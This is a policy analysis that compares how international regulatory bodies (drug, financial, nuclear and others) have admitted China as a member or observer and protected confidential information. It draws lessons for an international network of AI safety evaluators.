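Medical device regulators have their own club, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which runs an exchange for quickly sharing safety data and reports of harm to patients. China joined the exchange in 2019, alongside regulators from Europe, Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and the United States, as Brennan (2019) reported in *China Joins IMDRF's Safety Information Exchange Program*. China already sat on the forum's management committee and was leading work on the clinical evaluation of devices.

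Joining the exchange does not by itself give a regulator access to confidential information. The regulators involved have noted that they need more bilateral confidentiality arrangements before they can share it. A regulator that is willing to warn China about a faulty device, but not to hand over a manufacturer's confidential file, can presumably protect the file by leaving the bilateral agreement unsigned, without keeping China out of the exchange.

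### Why drug regulation was the easier case

The ICH writes standards for publication. An observer in the Assembly may hear about a guideline early, but the public sees the draft at the consultation stage, and the ICH has posted its agendas and working group plans online since 2013. AI evaluators also publish guidance, but some of what they would need to compare, such as elicitation techniques, is too sensitive to share with a rival.

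ICH work can involve confidential material. When a working group revised the guideline on cancer studies in rodents, companies sent confidential assessments of their own drugs to the regulators in each region. By 2017 the regulators had collected 40 of these assessments and summary reports, and the working group planned to use the results in drafting it. The ICH could do this because it wanted a general rule about testing, and the group did not necessarily need every company's file to reach one. A joint test of an AI model is harder to divide up this way because the evaluators are trying to find out why their methods give different scores.

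Commercial interests also favoured admitting China. Foreign companies wanted to sell there sooner and run trials at Chinese sites, while Chinese companies wanted to export. EFPIA and its American counterpart supplied speakers for the regulator's training courses. AI companies would also gain from common tests, but an American government that sees Chinese AI as a strategic threat may not regard faster progress in China as a benefit.

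Hostile governments can sit together in the ICH with little apparent difficulty. In 2021 the regulators of Cuba, Iran and Russia were observers at the ICH, which the US FDA helped to found.

China's drug regulator also had the authority to implement its commitments by issuing the ICH's texts as Chinese rules, training reviewers to apply them and submitting the results to an outside check. CnAISDA has no comparable powers. The Network has also only just completed its first guidance document, so a Chinese evaluator has little to implement so far as proof of good faith.

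## The Financial Stability Board and its regional groups

China also skipped the observer stage at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators to look for weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinate reforms. Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, excluded China from 1999 until the financial crisis, when it invited every G20 country that did not yet belong. China has been a full member since 2009. The FSB is therefore an example of a club that admitted China under pressure after excluding it, but it provides no evidence of how China fares as an observer.

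The FSB provides a model for dealing with outsiders. About 70 non-member jurisdictions take part in its six regional groups but have no part in its decisions. Asian AI evaluators could in principle set up a similar group that included China.

### What the FSB does

The FSB monitors risks to the financial system, coordinates the bodies that write standards for banks, insurers and securities markets, and checks whether its members carry out agreed reforms. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) creates no legal rights or obligations, so the FSB's recommendations take effect only through members' own laws and regulators.

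The FSB's *Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts 70 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international bodies, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The plenary takes all decisions by consensus. Its members are mostly central bank governors, deputy finance ministers and heads of regulators. A secretariat of up to 40 people in Basel supports them, and the Network has no known equivalent of this secretariat.

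### The 2009 enlargement

The G7, a group of rich democracies, founded the Financial Stability Forum in 1999. Hong Kong and Singapore had seats before it expanded, but mainland China did not.

In November 2008, G20 finance ministers and central bank governors declared that the Forum "must expand to a broader membership of emerging economies". Its chairman, Mario Draghi, strongly supported the call within days (The Global Treasurer, *Financial Stability Forum Chairman Supports the G20 Call*, 2008). Four months later, the Forum invited Spain, the European Commission and the eleven G20 countries that were not yet members, including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, to join (BIS, *Financial Stability Forum decides to broaden its membership*, 2009). In April 2009, G20 leaders relaunched the Forum as the FSB with a broader mandate.

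The pressure to expand came from the G20, which already included China and whose ministers could tell the Forum to admit more members. The Network has no known parent body of this kind. The Forum's members also did not have to judge China individually, since it joined with ten other countries that met the same criterion. Nothing in the announcement suggests a trial period or an entry test like the ICH's three guidelines.

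The Forum had a practical reason to agree, because it worked by pooling what national regulators knew about emerging threats. Its secretary-general, Svein Andresen, said in *New members will boost surveillance, FSF says* that the newcomers would "improve the flow of information". Other clubs were under the same pressure, and that week the Basel Committee (2009), which sets standards for bank supervision, invited China and six other countries to join. Xinhua's *BRIC countries demand more say in financial system reform* (2009) reports that the finance ministers of Brazil, Russia, India and China welcomed the Forum's decision and also called for a greater say in financial reform.

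A serious incident involving a Chinese AI model might put similar pressure on the Network. But the financial crisis made regulators want more information from one another, while an AI incident could just as easily make governments more secretive.

### What China gained, and what it owes

China now has three seats in the plenary, the same number as the United States. China's central bank governor also sits on the committee that guides the FSB's work between plenaries, according to the FSB's *Members of the Steering Committee*. Because the plenary works by consensus, China can in principle hold up any decision, including one to admit a new member.

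Members would also find it hard to take that position away. The charter has no clause on suspension, and the plenary decides on membership by consensus. The OECD has suspended Russia since the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia is formally still a member of the FSB, although its authorities have "agreed not to participate" in meetings for now. A government worried about admitting China to the Network could reasonably prefer a status that is easier to withdraw.

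Chinese and American officials already belong to one club that works on AI, the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In June 2026 the FSB consulted on sound practices for financial firms that use AI. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, warned G20 ministers about risks from the most advanced models, in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). The FSB is concerned with how AI affects the financial system, a much less sensitive subject than how to get dangerous capabilities out of a model.

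Membership comes with duties. Under the charter, member jurisdictions commit to:

- pursue financial stability
- keep their financial sectors open and transparent
- implement international financial standards
- undergo periodic peer reviews, which draw on published assessments by the IMF and the World Bank
- take part in monitoring of whether they have carried out agreed reforms

In a peer review, members examine one another's record. Some reviews, such as the FSB's *Thematic review on public sector backstop funding mechanisms* (October 2026), cover a single topic across many jurisdictions. The FSB also reports periodically on how well members meet their commitments.

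The FSB can't force its members to comply, and results have been mixed. A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* summarises an FSB assessment that found members had not fully achieved timely and consistent implementation, despite active monitoring. Peer review of evaluators would probably be harder still, because an evaluator might have to show that its tests were sound by revealing the elicitation techniques it most wanted to protect.

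### What outsiders may discuss, and what they may decide

The FSB's charter has no observer or associate status. Non-members can join a regional consultative group, be invited to a particular meeting, or take part in a working group. The table draws on the charter, the FSB's *Procedural Guidelines* (2021), and the plan for the regional groups in *Financial Stability Board proposes to establish regional consultative groups* (FSB, 2010).

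| | Member | Non-member co-chair of a regional group | Other non-member in a regional group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary meetings | Entitled to attend | By invitation | By invitation, for all or part of a meeting |
| Plenary papers | Normally at least eight weekdays before the meeting | All papers, at the same time as members, if invited and attending | Within 14 days after the meeting, unless members withhold a paper |
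| Plenary agenda | May propose items; the chair decides | May propose issues through the group | May propose issues through the group |
| Working groups | Usual source of experts | Possible | Possible |
| Part in decisions | Yes | No | No |

The FSB has six regional groups, which cover Asia, Europe, the Americas, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a bloc of former Soviet republics. Each group has two chairs who serve two-year terms. The group's FSB members choose one and its non-members choose the other. A group typically meets twice a year to discuss risks in its region and the FSB's current and planned work. In November 2024, for example, the FSB (2024) reported that the Middle East and North Africa group had given its views on the proposed priorities for 2025.

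Most non-members see plenary papers only after the plenary has met, so they often comment too late to change the result. Under the original plan, a regional group can send its own papers to the plenary, but the co-chair from an FSB member presents them. The non-member co-chair, if invited to the plenary, receives all the papers in advance.

Under the 2010 plan, non-members in the regional groups took on most of a member's obligations but had no part in writing the rules. They were expected to pursue financial stability, keep their financial sectors open, implement international standards and undergo outside assessments.

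An invitation to a single meeting is easier to arrange. Under the charter, the FSB's chair can invite a non-member to all or part of a plenary after consulting the members, without needing every member to agree. The chair of a standing committee can do the same for that committee's meetings. Working group chairs can also select non-members for their expertise, so a non-member can help draft a text even though it will have no part in adopting it.

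### How the FSB protects confidential information

FSB members share information that could move markets or damage a bank if it leaked. Under the guidelines, they should not disclose non-public information to third parties unless the law requires it. Discussions in the plenary, committees and working groups are confidential, and the FSB does not publish summaries of its meetings.

The secretariat posts documents on a secure website. Members of a committee or working group can open that group's pages, and non-members in the regional groups have their own pages. Before each plenary, the secretariat lists the papers it intends to share with the regional groups. A member that objects to sharing a paper can have the plenary discuss it.

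The most sensitive information about individual banks probably circulates outside the FSB, in supervisory colleges, where the authorities that oversee the same international bank cooperate. The FSB sets guidelines for these colleges. A college can limit information to the authorities that need it, and evaluators could similarly limit detailed test results to those running the test.

The FSB's guidelines describe good practice but are not legally binding, so members depend on trust and on their own secrecy laws. These safeguards would do little to reassure an American evaluator asked to share elicitation techniques with a Chinese one. Separate document areas offer more protection, because the Chinese evaluator would never receive the sensitive papers.

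Regional groups can be much more open than the FSB's. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an anti-money-laundering body that China joined after a period as an observer, also works with regional bodies. Under FATF's principles, members of those bodies should have access to all FATF documents, including confidential ones, when FATF's own members do. If the Network created a regional group, it would have to choose between these two approaches before inviting China.

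### Would a regional group of Asian evaluators work?

Four members of the Network (Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore) already sit with China in the FSB's Asian group. FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* lists 17 jurisdictions in that group, eight of them FSB members. If the four set up an equivalent group for AI evaluators, one of them would chair it with someone from outside the Network, possibly from China. After its meetings, the Network would send papers to the group, leaving out anything a member had successfully objected to, and the group would send back comments.

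China would join a regional group of the Network as an outsider, whereas it is already a member of the FSB, and its FSB regional group exists to bring in non-members such as Cambodia and Sri Lanka. The FSB set up its regional groups in 2011, two years after it admitted China and the other large economies, so they have never had to satisfy a non-member as influential as China. China might also see a seat in a regional group as a snub, since Kenya is a full member of the Network.

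The FSB's regional groups seem useful to the countries in them. In its 2020 review, the FSB found that both members and non-members valued the groups, and that few other regional forums brought together finance ministries, bank supervisors and market regulators. The FSB agreed to involve non-members earlier, including through working groups, and in 2021 it added a question about their involvement to its template for setting up a working group. However, the reviewers came from the groups, and the published findings do not identify any FSB decision that the groups changed.

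The FSB does not appear to have published a newer review. In August 2026 it appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on how best to use the groups (FSB, 2026). It explained that progress on subjects such as crypto-assets depends on understanding what happens in non-member jurisdictions. The appointment suggests that the FSB still values the groups but thinks it could get more out of them.

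The FSB has a strong reason to consult outsiders. Its secretary general, John Schindler, argued in *Multilateralism, Utopia and the Financial Stability Board* (FSB, 2026) that financial risk moves to wherever the rules are weakest. AI models also cross borders, so the Network has some reason to care how China tests them. But the FSB's regional groups help spread established standards, while the Network has little guidance to spread so far.

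An Asian AI group would probably create new contact, since there seems to be no regular forum where these four evaluators meet Chinese ones. Singapore's work with BAAI, one of the institutions in CnAISDA, is a separate arrangement. But the four already compare methods and run joint testing exercises in the Network, and repeating this technical work in a second group would use up staff time. If the group also wrote its own guidance, the two texts could diverge, which would defeat the purpose of comparing methods. The group would do better to discuss the Network's published guidance and comment on drafts that members were willing to release.

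The group could meet without opening the Network's inner meetings, but four evaluators would attend both. Those four would need a written rule, similar to the FSB's rule on third parties, against passing on what they had learned in the Network. Informal contact would be harder to control. Schindler recalled a former FSB chair's view that the most important work happens between sessions, when colleagues can talk candidly. Such conversations would provide much of the benefit of meeting Chinese evaluators, but they would also be an obvious way for a sensitive technique to leak.

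An Asian group modelled on the FSB's would not include the United States or Britain. Washington might therefore find it easier to tolerate, but Beijing would gain no direct contact with the first two governments to set up evaluators. China has already not accepted more generous offers at the OECD. The group would also need non-members other than China. The FSB's Asian group has nine non-members, but if China were the only one here, the four evaluators could meet occasionally with their Chinese counterparts without creating a new body.

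## Nuclear regulators: closed associations and shared design reviews

The ICH and the FSB mostly work on general standards. Nuclear safety regulators also share findings on individual companies' products, often before those products go into operation, which is closer to what AI evaluators do. China is absent from two of the nuclear regulators' associations, but it was a founding member of the programme in which regulators reviewed new reactor designs together.

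### The International Nuclear Regulators Association

The International Nuclear Regulators Association (INRA) is a small club where the heads of national regulators meet, mainly to exchange views on policy. Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in Paris in May 1997, according to the American regulator, the NRC (1997). By September 2021 it had added only South Korea (NRC, *International Organizations*).

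China is not a member of INRA, although it is building more reactors than any other country. There is no public sign that its regulator has ever attended an INRA meeting, even as a guest, and INRA has no known observer grade. INRA resembles the Network in size and in how little it has published about admission. China probably lost little by staying outside, because the detailed technical work took place elsewhere.

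### WENRA's associates and observers

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) began in February 1999 with ten members. Its members write common safety requirements for nuclear plants and try to build them into their national rules. WENRA's *Membership* now lists 19 full members, three associates (Canada, Japan and Russia) and ten observers. The observers include Austria, Ireland, Belarus and the United States, but China has no status in the association.

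WENRA's membership grades seem to depend on geography and on whether a country has nuclear plants. The full members are all European. The American regulator is only an observer, so a low grade is evidently not a judgement on a regulator's competence.

Under WENRA's *Terms of Reference of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association* (2023), only full members take decisions, and they do so by consensus. A separate document, which WENRA does not appear to have published, sets out the other rights and duties of associates and observers. Applicants that meet the criteria can still be refused, because admission remains "a sovereign decision" of the full members. Applicants to the ICH have more certainty, because they know which guidelines they have to implement.

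At a plenary in Bonn in spring 2022, WENRA's members decided to stop inviting the Russian and Belarusian regulators to its activities "until further notice". WENRA still lists Russia as an associate and Belarus as an observer, each with a footnote. The terms of reference have no suspension clause, but the members did not need one because they could stop sending invitations. Reversing the decision would presumably take a consensus of the full members, including Ukraine.

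### The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme

In 2005 the American, French and Finnish regulators began to cooperate on licensing the EPR, a French reactor design. A year later this became the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). According to MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report*, regulators from ten countries took part from the start: Canada, China, Finland, France, Japan, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Annual Report* (2013) also names China as a founding member. China therefore never had to serve as an observer or associate.

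The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) supplied the secretariat for the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), but the members ran the programme themselves. China could therefore take part as an equal in MDEP while remaining an invitee in the NEA's own committees.

The heads of the regulators formed a Policy Group, which set the direction and decided who could join. Below it, a steering committee of senior staff supervised the working groups and approved their papers. Working groups on general issues, such as digital control systems, were open to every member. Those on a single reactor design were open only to regulators that were reviewing it, preparing to review it or overseeing its construction. Three interested regulators could start a design group.

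Membership of the programme did not include membership of every design group. China belonged to the groups on the EPR, the American AP1000, the Russian VVER and its own HPR1000, but not to those on the South Korean APR1400 or the advanced boiling water reactor. Each regulator kept the right to make its own licensing decisions and did not have to follow the groups' common positions.

Full membership was for "mature, experienced" regulators in countries that had committed to building new reactors or had firm plans to. According to the NEA, the Policy Group examined the duties and legal framework of India's regulator before India joined in April 2012 as the first new member since 2006.

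The Policy Group created an associate grade in January 2011 for regulators that had never licensed a reactor. To qualify, a regulator had to be actively involved in reviewing a relevant design, be ready to contribute, and have an agreement with the reactor's vendor on the use of the vendor's confidential information. This last condition gave the vendor some control over who became an associate.

The United Arab Emirates' regulator joined on these terms in 2012, as the NEA announced in *UAE nuclear regulator joins the Multinational design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)* (2012). It participated fully in the APR1400 group and could observe the steering committee and the issue groups. By 2021 it was a full member and led the APR1400 group.

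### China's part in the design groups

| | EPR | AP1000 | HPR1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the design | France | United States | China |
| Regulators that took part, not all for the whole period | Canada, China, Finland, France, India, Sweden, UK, US | Canada, China, India, UK, US | Argentina, China, South Africa, UK |
| Common positions | 8 | 3 | 3, and a fourth awaiting release |
| Technical reports | 7 | 6 | 3 |
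| Closed | 2021 | 2021 | 2026 |

China could contribute to the first two groups because it was among the first countries to build both designs, with two EPRs at Taishan and four AP1000s at Sanmen and Haiyang. China and Britain joined the EPR group in November 2008. According to MDEP, the regulators of China, Canada, Britain and the United States first proposed the AP1000 group.

The cooperation extended to factories, where MDEP's group for inspecting component makers arranged for one regulator to watch another at work. In a witnessed inspection, the host regulator applies its own criteria and the visitor learns how far it can trust the result. In 2012 China's regulator took part in two American-led inspections of US manufacturers that made valves for the AP1000. One covered the testing of check valves, and the other the design and manufacture of squib valves, which trigger the reactor's emergency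 cooling.

One report by the AP1000 group is especially relevant to AI evaluators. Some tests check a design rather than an individual plant, so running them on the first plant built may be enough. In 2018 MDEP issued a common position on when the operator of a later plant can rely on such a test instead of repeating it. The group's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (MDEP, 2021) examines how this worked for the AP1000.

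The Chinese, Indian and American regulators took part in the discussions and supported the report. On the same day they approved MDEP's *Technical Report on Hot Functional and Startup Testing Lessons Learnt* (2021), which drew on tests at Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1 in China. At the time the United States still had AP1000s under construction. The American regulator endorsed lessons from Chinese plants even though relations between the two governments were already poor. This is close to the mutual recognition of results that The Future Society suggested for AI evaluators, though each regulator decided for itself whether to accept a particular test.

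In the HPR1000 group, China was the reactor's country of origin and the other members were learning about the design. The group first met in Beijing in March 2018. According to MDEP's *HPR1000WG Closure Report* (2026), the group compared two versions of the reactor, one with 29 devices for removing hydrogen during a severe accident and the other with 33, and published a technical report on whether they could prevent an explosion.

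Britain approved the design in January 2022, five years after starting its review, but the project to build it there ended and the British regulator left the group that year. China was by then licensing one unit after another, while Argentina and South Africa had no active project. The remaining members found it hard to choose work that would benefit all of them and decided in December 2025 to close the group.

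The evidence that MDEP improved reviews comes mostly from MDEP itself. In its 2012 self-assessment, both members and outside organisations rated the exchange of information on design reviews as the programme's most effective feature. The biggest obstacle to taking part was "other regulatory work of higher priority". Evaluators with small staffs would probably face the same obstacle.

### How MDEP handled company secrets

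A reactor vendor's file contains trade secrets, and the regulators in a design group often needed to discuss them. MDEP gave different audiences access to different material:

| Material | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Final common positions, technical reports and annual reports | Anyone |
| General area of MDEP's online library | All member regulators |
| Restricted area of the library for each design group | Regulators in that group |
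| Information marked as proprietary | Staff in the relevant group who needed it for their work |

The *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Terms of Reference* (2022) include a protocol on trade secrets. A regulator that discloses a secret must mark it. Recipients may use it only for the programme's work and may not pass it to third parties without the discloser's consent. A recipient whose national law requires it to release the information must warn the discloser first. A regulator that can't comply with the restrictions must say so, and the discloser then decides whether to share anything with it. These duties continue after a member leaves and after the programme ends.

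The protocol has no penalty for a breach. It describes bilateral agreements as the most efficient way to exchange proprietary information, and it exists partly because some members had not signed such agreements with one another. A regulator that doubted a partner would keep a document confidential could also withhold it.

The groups separated confidential material from publishable findings in their reports. The EPR group compared members' estimates of the likelihood of accidents such as a loss of outside power. It planned a restricted version of the comparison for April 2013 and a public one for that October. The HPR1000 group agreed with the Chinese vendor to publish general test methods and high-level results, and to omit or black out details that could hurt the vendor's competitive position.

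MDEP acknowledged that vendors still worried about how many regulators could access the library, and that the terms for sharing information varied between countries. In its last work plan, the AP1000 group reminded its members to take care when sharing proprietary or sensitive information, even with other MDEP regulators.

MDEP relied on national rules for security matters. The protocol covers trade secrets but not state secrets, and members still had to consider whether their export licences allowed them to share a document. The programme published a common position on how cybersecurity features affect digital safety systems, but this was general guidance for reviewing a type of equipment. Members presumably kept anything classified out of MDEP. AI evaluators would find that harder because they test, among other things, whether models can help with a cyberattack.

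### What became of the programme

In 2019 the Policy Group decided to end MDEP in its existing form because the EPR, AP1000 and APR1400 groups would soon finish their work. The decision came well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it was not a reaction to the war.

Eight regulators (from Argentina, China, Finland, Hungary, Russia, South Africa, Turkey and the United Kingdom) continued the cooperation under new rules in 2022. A Management Board of all members replaced the Policy Group and the steering committee, and it admits new members by consensus. Finland and Britain have since left, so none of the three countries that started the cooperation is still a member. The only design group Britain belonged to had lost its purpose when the HPR1000 project ended there. Finland's reason for leaving is less clear.

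In late 2024 the programme started groups on high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, one of which China already operates, and on small and medium-sized light-water reactors, as described in MDEP's *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2024 to June 2025* (2026). A Russian official chaired the Management Board from 2022 until September 2025, when a Turkish official took over and the Russian became vice-chair, according to NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)*.

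Much of the MDEP work that interested Western regulators moved to the NEA's Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities. Between 2017 and 2018 the committee took over MDEP's groups on engineering codes, digital controls and the advanced boiling water reactor. The EPR group's remaining work and the inspections of component makers were due to move there from 2022.

China has a much weaker position there, as an invitee that has not taken up the OECD's offer of participant status. The NEA's July 2026 entry for the committee showed no change in China's status and marked Russia as suspended. China was a full member of MDEP's groups on codes and digital controls, but it now needs an invitation to each meeting of their successors.

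The NEA thus excludes Russia from its own committee while providing the secretariat for a programme whose vice-chair is Russian. Members of the Network could likewise work with China in a separate project without giving it a seat in the Network. But such a project can lose its value to one side, as MDEP did for China when the American, French and Finnish regulators left and China kept its full membership but lost regular contact with them there.

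### Is an unreleased AI model like a reactor design?

In both reviews, a company submits a product to a government body before putting it into use, and the body needs confidential information to judge it. Several governments may examine nearly the same product and reach different results because their methods differ. Finding out why results differed was a large part of MDEP's work, and it is also the purpose of a joint testing exercise.

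Commercial incentives are different for AI, however. Westinghouse had already sold AP1000 reactors to China and needed the Chinese regulator's approval for them to operate, so it had to share its design with that regulator whether or not MDEP existed. An American AI company that does not sell its models in China has no comparable reason to let a Chinese evaluator see one before release.

AI secrets are also more dangerous to lose than reactor designs. A country that stole a reactor design would still need specialised factories, fuel and years of construction to use it. Someone who stole an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model within days given enough computing power. A Chinese evaluator could test a model through a controlled connection without receiving the weights, but it would still learn what the model can do and possibly how to get around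 its safeguards.

MDEP could publish the number of hydrogen devices in a reactor without helping anyone sabotage it. In AI evaluation, the evidence for a finding is sometimes dangerous to publish. If an evaluator finds that a particular way of prompting makes a model produce working attack code, publishing the prompt would support the result but also help others misuse the model. The evaluator can publish the score and withhold the prompt, but then other evaluators can't check the score.

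Reactor reviews also allow more time than AI evaluations. Britain spent five years reviewing the HPR1000, and the EPR group worked on one design for 13 years. A company may release an AI model within weeks of giving evaluators access, which leaves little time to agree on who may see which document.

MDEP is therefore a weak precedent for giving Chinese evaluators access to an unreleased American model. It is a better precedent for joint work on a model both sides can already obtain, such as one with published weights. The evaluators could then compare methods without needing a company's consent to share the model, though they would still have to decide which elicitation techniques to disclose.

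## What China did as observer or associate in other bodies

China joined the ICH, the Financial Stability Board and MDEP without first serving as an observer, so its record there is little evidence of how it would use observer or associate status among AI evaluators. Five other bodies, which deal with money laundering, oil, government contracts, sovereign debt and the Arctic, are more useful because China has held partial status in each. It became a full member of one within two and a half years, but has been an observer in another since 2002. A forum on steel is a useful contrast because China entered it as a full member and then left.

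### The Financial Action Task Force

FATF sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and its members evaluate one another's compliance. China had little involvement at first. In late 2004, a European regulator called China's part in international efforts "minimal", according to *FATF invite for China*.

China first attended a FATF plenary as an observer in February 2005. According to FATF (2005), China had promised to implement FATF's recommendations, undergo an evaluation and take an active part in fighting money laundering. FATF also said that China could become a member after a successful evaluation.

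According to FATF, the current procedure requires a minister to make the commitments in writing, and FATF's president then leads a visit to check them. The plenary offers an observer seat only after reading the report on that visit, which covers whether the country could reach a satisfactory level of compliance within three years.

China moved quickly toward FATF membership. It had already helped found a regional anti-money-laundering group for Eurasia in October 2004, and Shanghai hosted that group's second plenary in April 2005. China was also drafting an anti-money-laundering law, which Moir described as a prerequisite for membership in *China FATF bid to heat up war on dirty money*. It passed the law in late 2006 and issued detailed rules on reporting suspicious transactions on 11 June 2007. FATF announced China's membership later that month, according to China Daily's *China joins FATF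 anti-money laundering body* (2007). Membership was expected to help Chinese banks expand overseas, according to Central Banking's *Chinense membership of FATF*.

FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of China* (2007) praised the speed of the legal changes but found that prosecutors seemed reluctant to pursue money laundering as an offence in its own right. The rules covered too few businesses outside finance, and information on who ultimately owned companies was unavailable. FATF admitted China anyway and required it to report on its progress at every plenary. It reduced this to once a year in October 2008 and later to once every two years, according to FATF's *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China*.

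Some of the gaps lasted a long time. After another full evaluation in 2019, FATF again put China under closer monitoring. FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022) rated China compliant or largely compliant on 31 of 40 recommendations and non-compliant on four. Judging by the earlier ratings on FATF's *China* page, three of those four concern businesses and professions outside finance, and the fourth the ownership of trusts and similar arrangements. The 2007 evaluators had raised much the same problems.

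When China was about to take over FATF's presidency in 2019, FDD (2019), a hawkish Washington think tank, objected that money launderers and sanctions evaders were exploiting serious deficiencies in China's own system. *The Limits of Policy Diffusion* (Heilmann and Schulte-Kulkmann, 2011) had found a similar weakness in enforcement. Chinese policymakers wanted international recognition and new regulatory tools, but they also wanted tight domestic control, and officials could weaken or even neutralise the global standards by choosing when to enforce them.

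FATF probably influenced China most before China became a member. China passed its first anti-money-laundering law less than two years after becoming an observer. The revised law took five years of deliberation and came into force only in January 2025, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2024).

### The International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) began in 1974 as a club of oil-importing countries that would hold emergency stocks and release them together. Its members must belong to the OECD and hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of net imports, according to the IEA. China therefore cannot join unless it first joins the OECD.

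Association lets China get around part of this barrier. China and five other large economies declared their interest in association in November 2013 (IEA, 2013). On 18 November 2015, China, Indonesia and Thailand became the first association countries. Under the 2015 declaration (IEA, 2015), they can attend meetings of several working parties and of five standing groups and committees, including those on the oil market, energy technology and emergency questions. They also get priority for training and for placements in the IEA's secretariat.

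The declaration describes the relationship as non-binding. Association countries have no vote, pay no regular contributions and do not sit on the Governing Board, according to Dialogue Earth's *It's time for global energy bodies to embrace China*. According to the IEA, the Board is its main decision-making body, and its decisions bind all members. China can therefore attend a group that discusses how to prepare for an oil emergency, but it has no part in deciding how to respond to one.

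In March 2026, war in the Middle East cut exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. The 32 member governments of the International Energy Agency (IEA) held an extraordinary meeting and agreed the next day to release 400 million barrels of oil, the most in the agency's history (IEA, 2026). China had no vote on the release and no obligation to contribute to it.

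China acted on its own. Days after the war began, Beijing told its leading refiners to stop exporting diesel and petrol, according to CFR's *China and Climate*. Several other countries in the region also restricted exports, but China's reserves were large enough to matter to everyone. The US Energy Information Administration's *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026) put them at nearly 1.4 billion barrels in December 2025, more than three times the IEA's release. The government held only about 360 million of those barrels, and the rest were commercial stocks.

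The EIA had to estimate these figures because China does not report its oil inventories. In 2015 China had declared a common intention to build emergency reserves, to work with the IEA on using them in a crisis, and to improve its energy data. It has built the reserves, though it had its own reasons to. After ten years of association, the IEA's members still had no official figure for China's stockpile, the largest in the world.

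An AI evaluator network could divide its work in the same way, opening technical meetings to China and reserving the response to a serious incident for members. The drawback would also be the same, since a non-binding association would not oblige China to provide information during an incident, when members would most want it.

### The WTO's procurement agreement

Only some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have joined its Agreement on Government Procurement. Each party opens a list of its government contracts to bidders from the others. When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it promised to become an observer to the agreement and to start negotiating its entry "as soon as possible". It became an observer in February 2002.

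Under the current text, any WTO member can become an observer by notifying the committee in writing, so the parties cannot stop a rival from becoming one. Observers can join the committee's discussions, but only the parties make decisions.

Becoming a party is much harder because the requirements are not fixed. A candidate offers to open certain contracts, the existing parties ask for more, and the two sides bargain until all the parties are satisfied. China applied in December 2007 and had made seven offers by October 2019. The first covered only central government bodies. Later offers added provinces and some state-owned enterprises, and the seventh added military bodies. The United States and the European Union wanted China to include more state-owned enterprises and open smaller contracts.

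China is still not a party. Its offers grew, but the bargaining over entry explains that better than its observer status does, since China made no offer in its first five years as an observer. Australia also waited this long, becoming an observer in 1996 and joining in 2019.

Because of the delay, foreign companies have no right under the agreement to bid for Chinese government contracts, and Chinese companies have no such right in the parties' markets. Beijing has apparently judged that access to those markets is not worth opening its own as far as the parties want.

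### The Paris Club

The Paris Club is an informal group of creditor governments that negotiates together when a country cannot repay its debts. Its members share information about what they are owed, act by consensus and expect a debtor to seek comparable terms from its other creditors. China is one of the world's largest official lenders but takes part only occasionally, as what the club calls an ad hoc participant.

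An ad hoc participant can join a debt negotiation or one of the Paris Club's monthly discussions if the permanent members and the debtor country agree. It must follow the club's practices in any session it attends. This resembles the OECD's invitee grade, except that the debtor must also agree.

China once seemed likely to join the Paris Club. Leaders at the G20 summit it hosted in Hangzhou in September 2016 welcomed its "regular participation" in the club's meetings and mentioned further discussions on possible membership. South Korea and Brazil joined that year and South Africa followed in 2022, but China did not join.

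China's lending practices are a likely reason it has not joined the Paris Club. In *How China Lends* (2021), Anna Gelpern and colleagues examined 100 loan contracts between Chinese state-owned lenders and foreign governments. Many had confidentiality clauses, and close to three-quarters had terms that kept the debt out of Paris Club restructurings. As a member, China would have to tell other creditors about its loans and give up negotiating its own deals with debtors. It is also a large enough lender that it can usually get a debtor to negotiate without the club's help.

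China has nevertheless cooperated with the club's members elsewhere. In November 2020 the G20 and the Paris Club agreed on a Common Framework for restructuring the debts of poor countries. China and France led the committee of Zambia's official creditors, which agreed in June 2023 to restructure about $6.3 billion. This was a real change in Chinese practice, but China made it as an equal. Sri Lanka was too rich to qualify for the framework. When it defaulted, China stayed out of the creditor committee that France, India and Japan led and made its own deal.

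### The Arctic Council

The Arctic Council brings together the eight states with Arctic territory and six organisations of indigenous peoples, mainly to cooperate on the environment and sustainable development. Its founding declaration excludes military security. China attended meetings as an ad hoc observer from 2007. In May 2013, at the ministerial meeting in Kiruna, Sweden, it became a regular observer, alongside India, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

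The Council had set its criteria for observers two years earlier. An applicant has to recognise the Arctic states' sovereignty and jurisdiction in the region, respect the interests of indigenous peoples and show that it can contribute to the Council's work. China accepted these terms, but doing so could never lead to membership, which is open only to Arctic states.

Observers at the Arctic Council contribute mostly through its working groups. Chinese experts, for example, have contributed to work on migratory birds, because some species that breed in the Arctic stop to feed on China's coast. Observers can propose a project only through an Arctic state or an indigenous organisation, and their combined funding for it normally cannot exceed what the Arctic states provide. The chair of a meeting may let observers speak after the Arctic states and the indigenous organisations.

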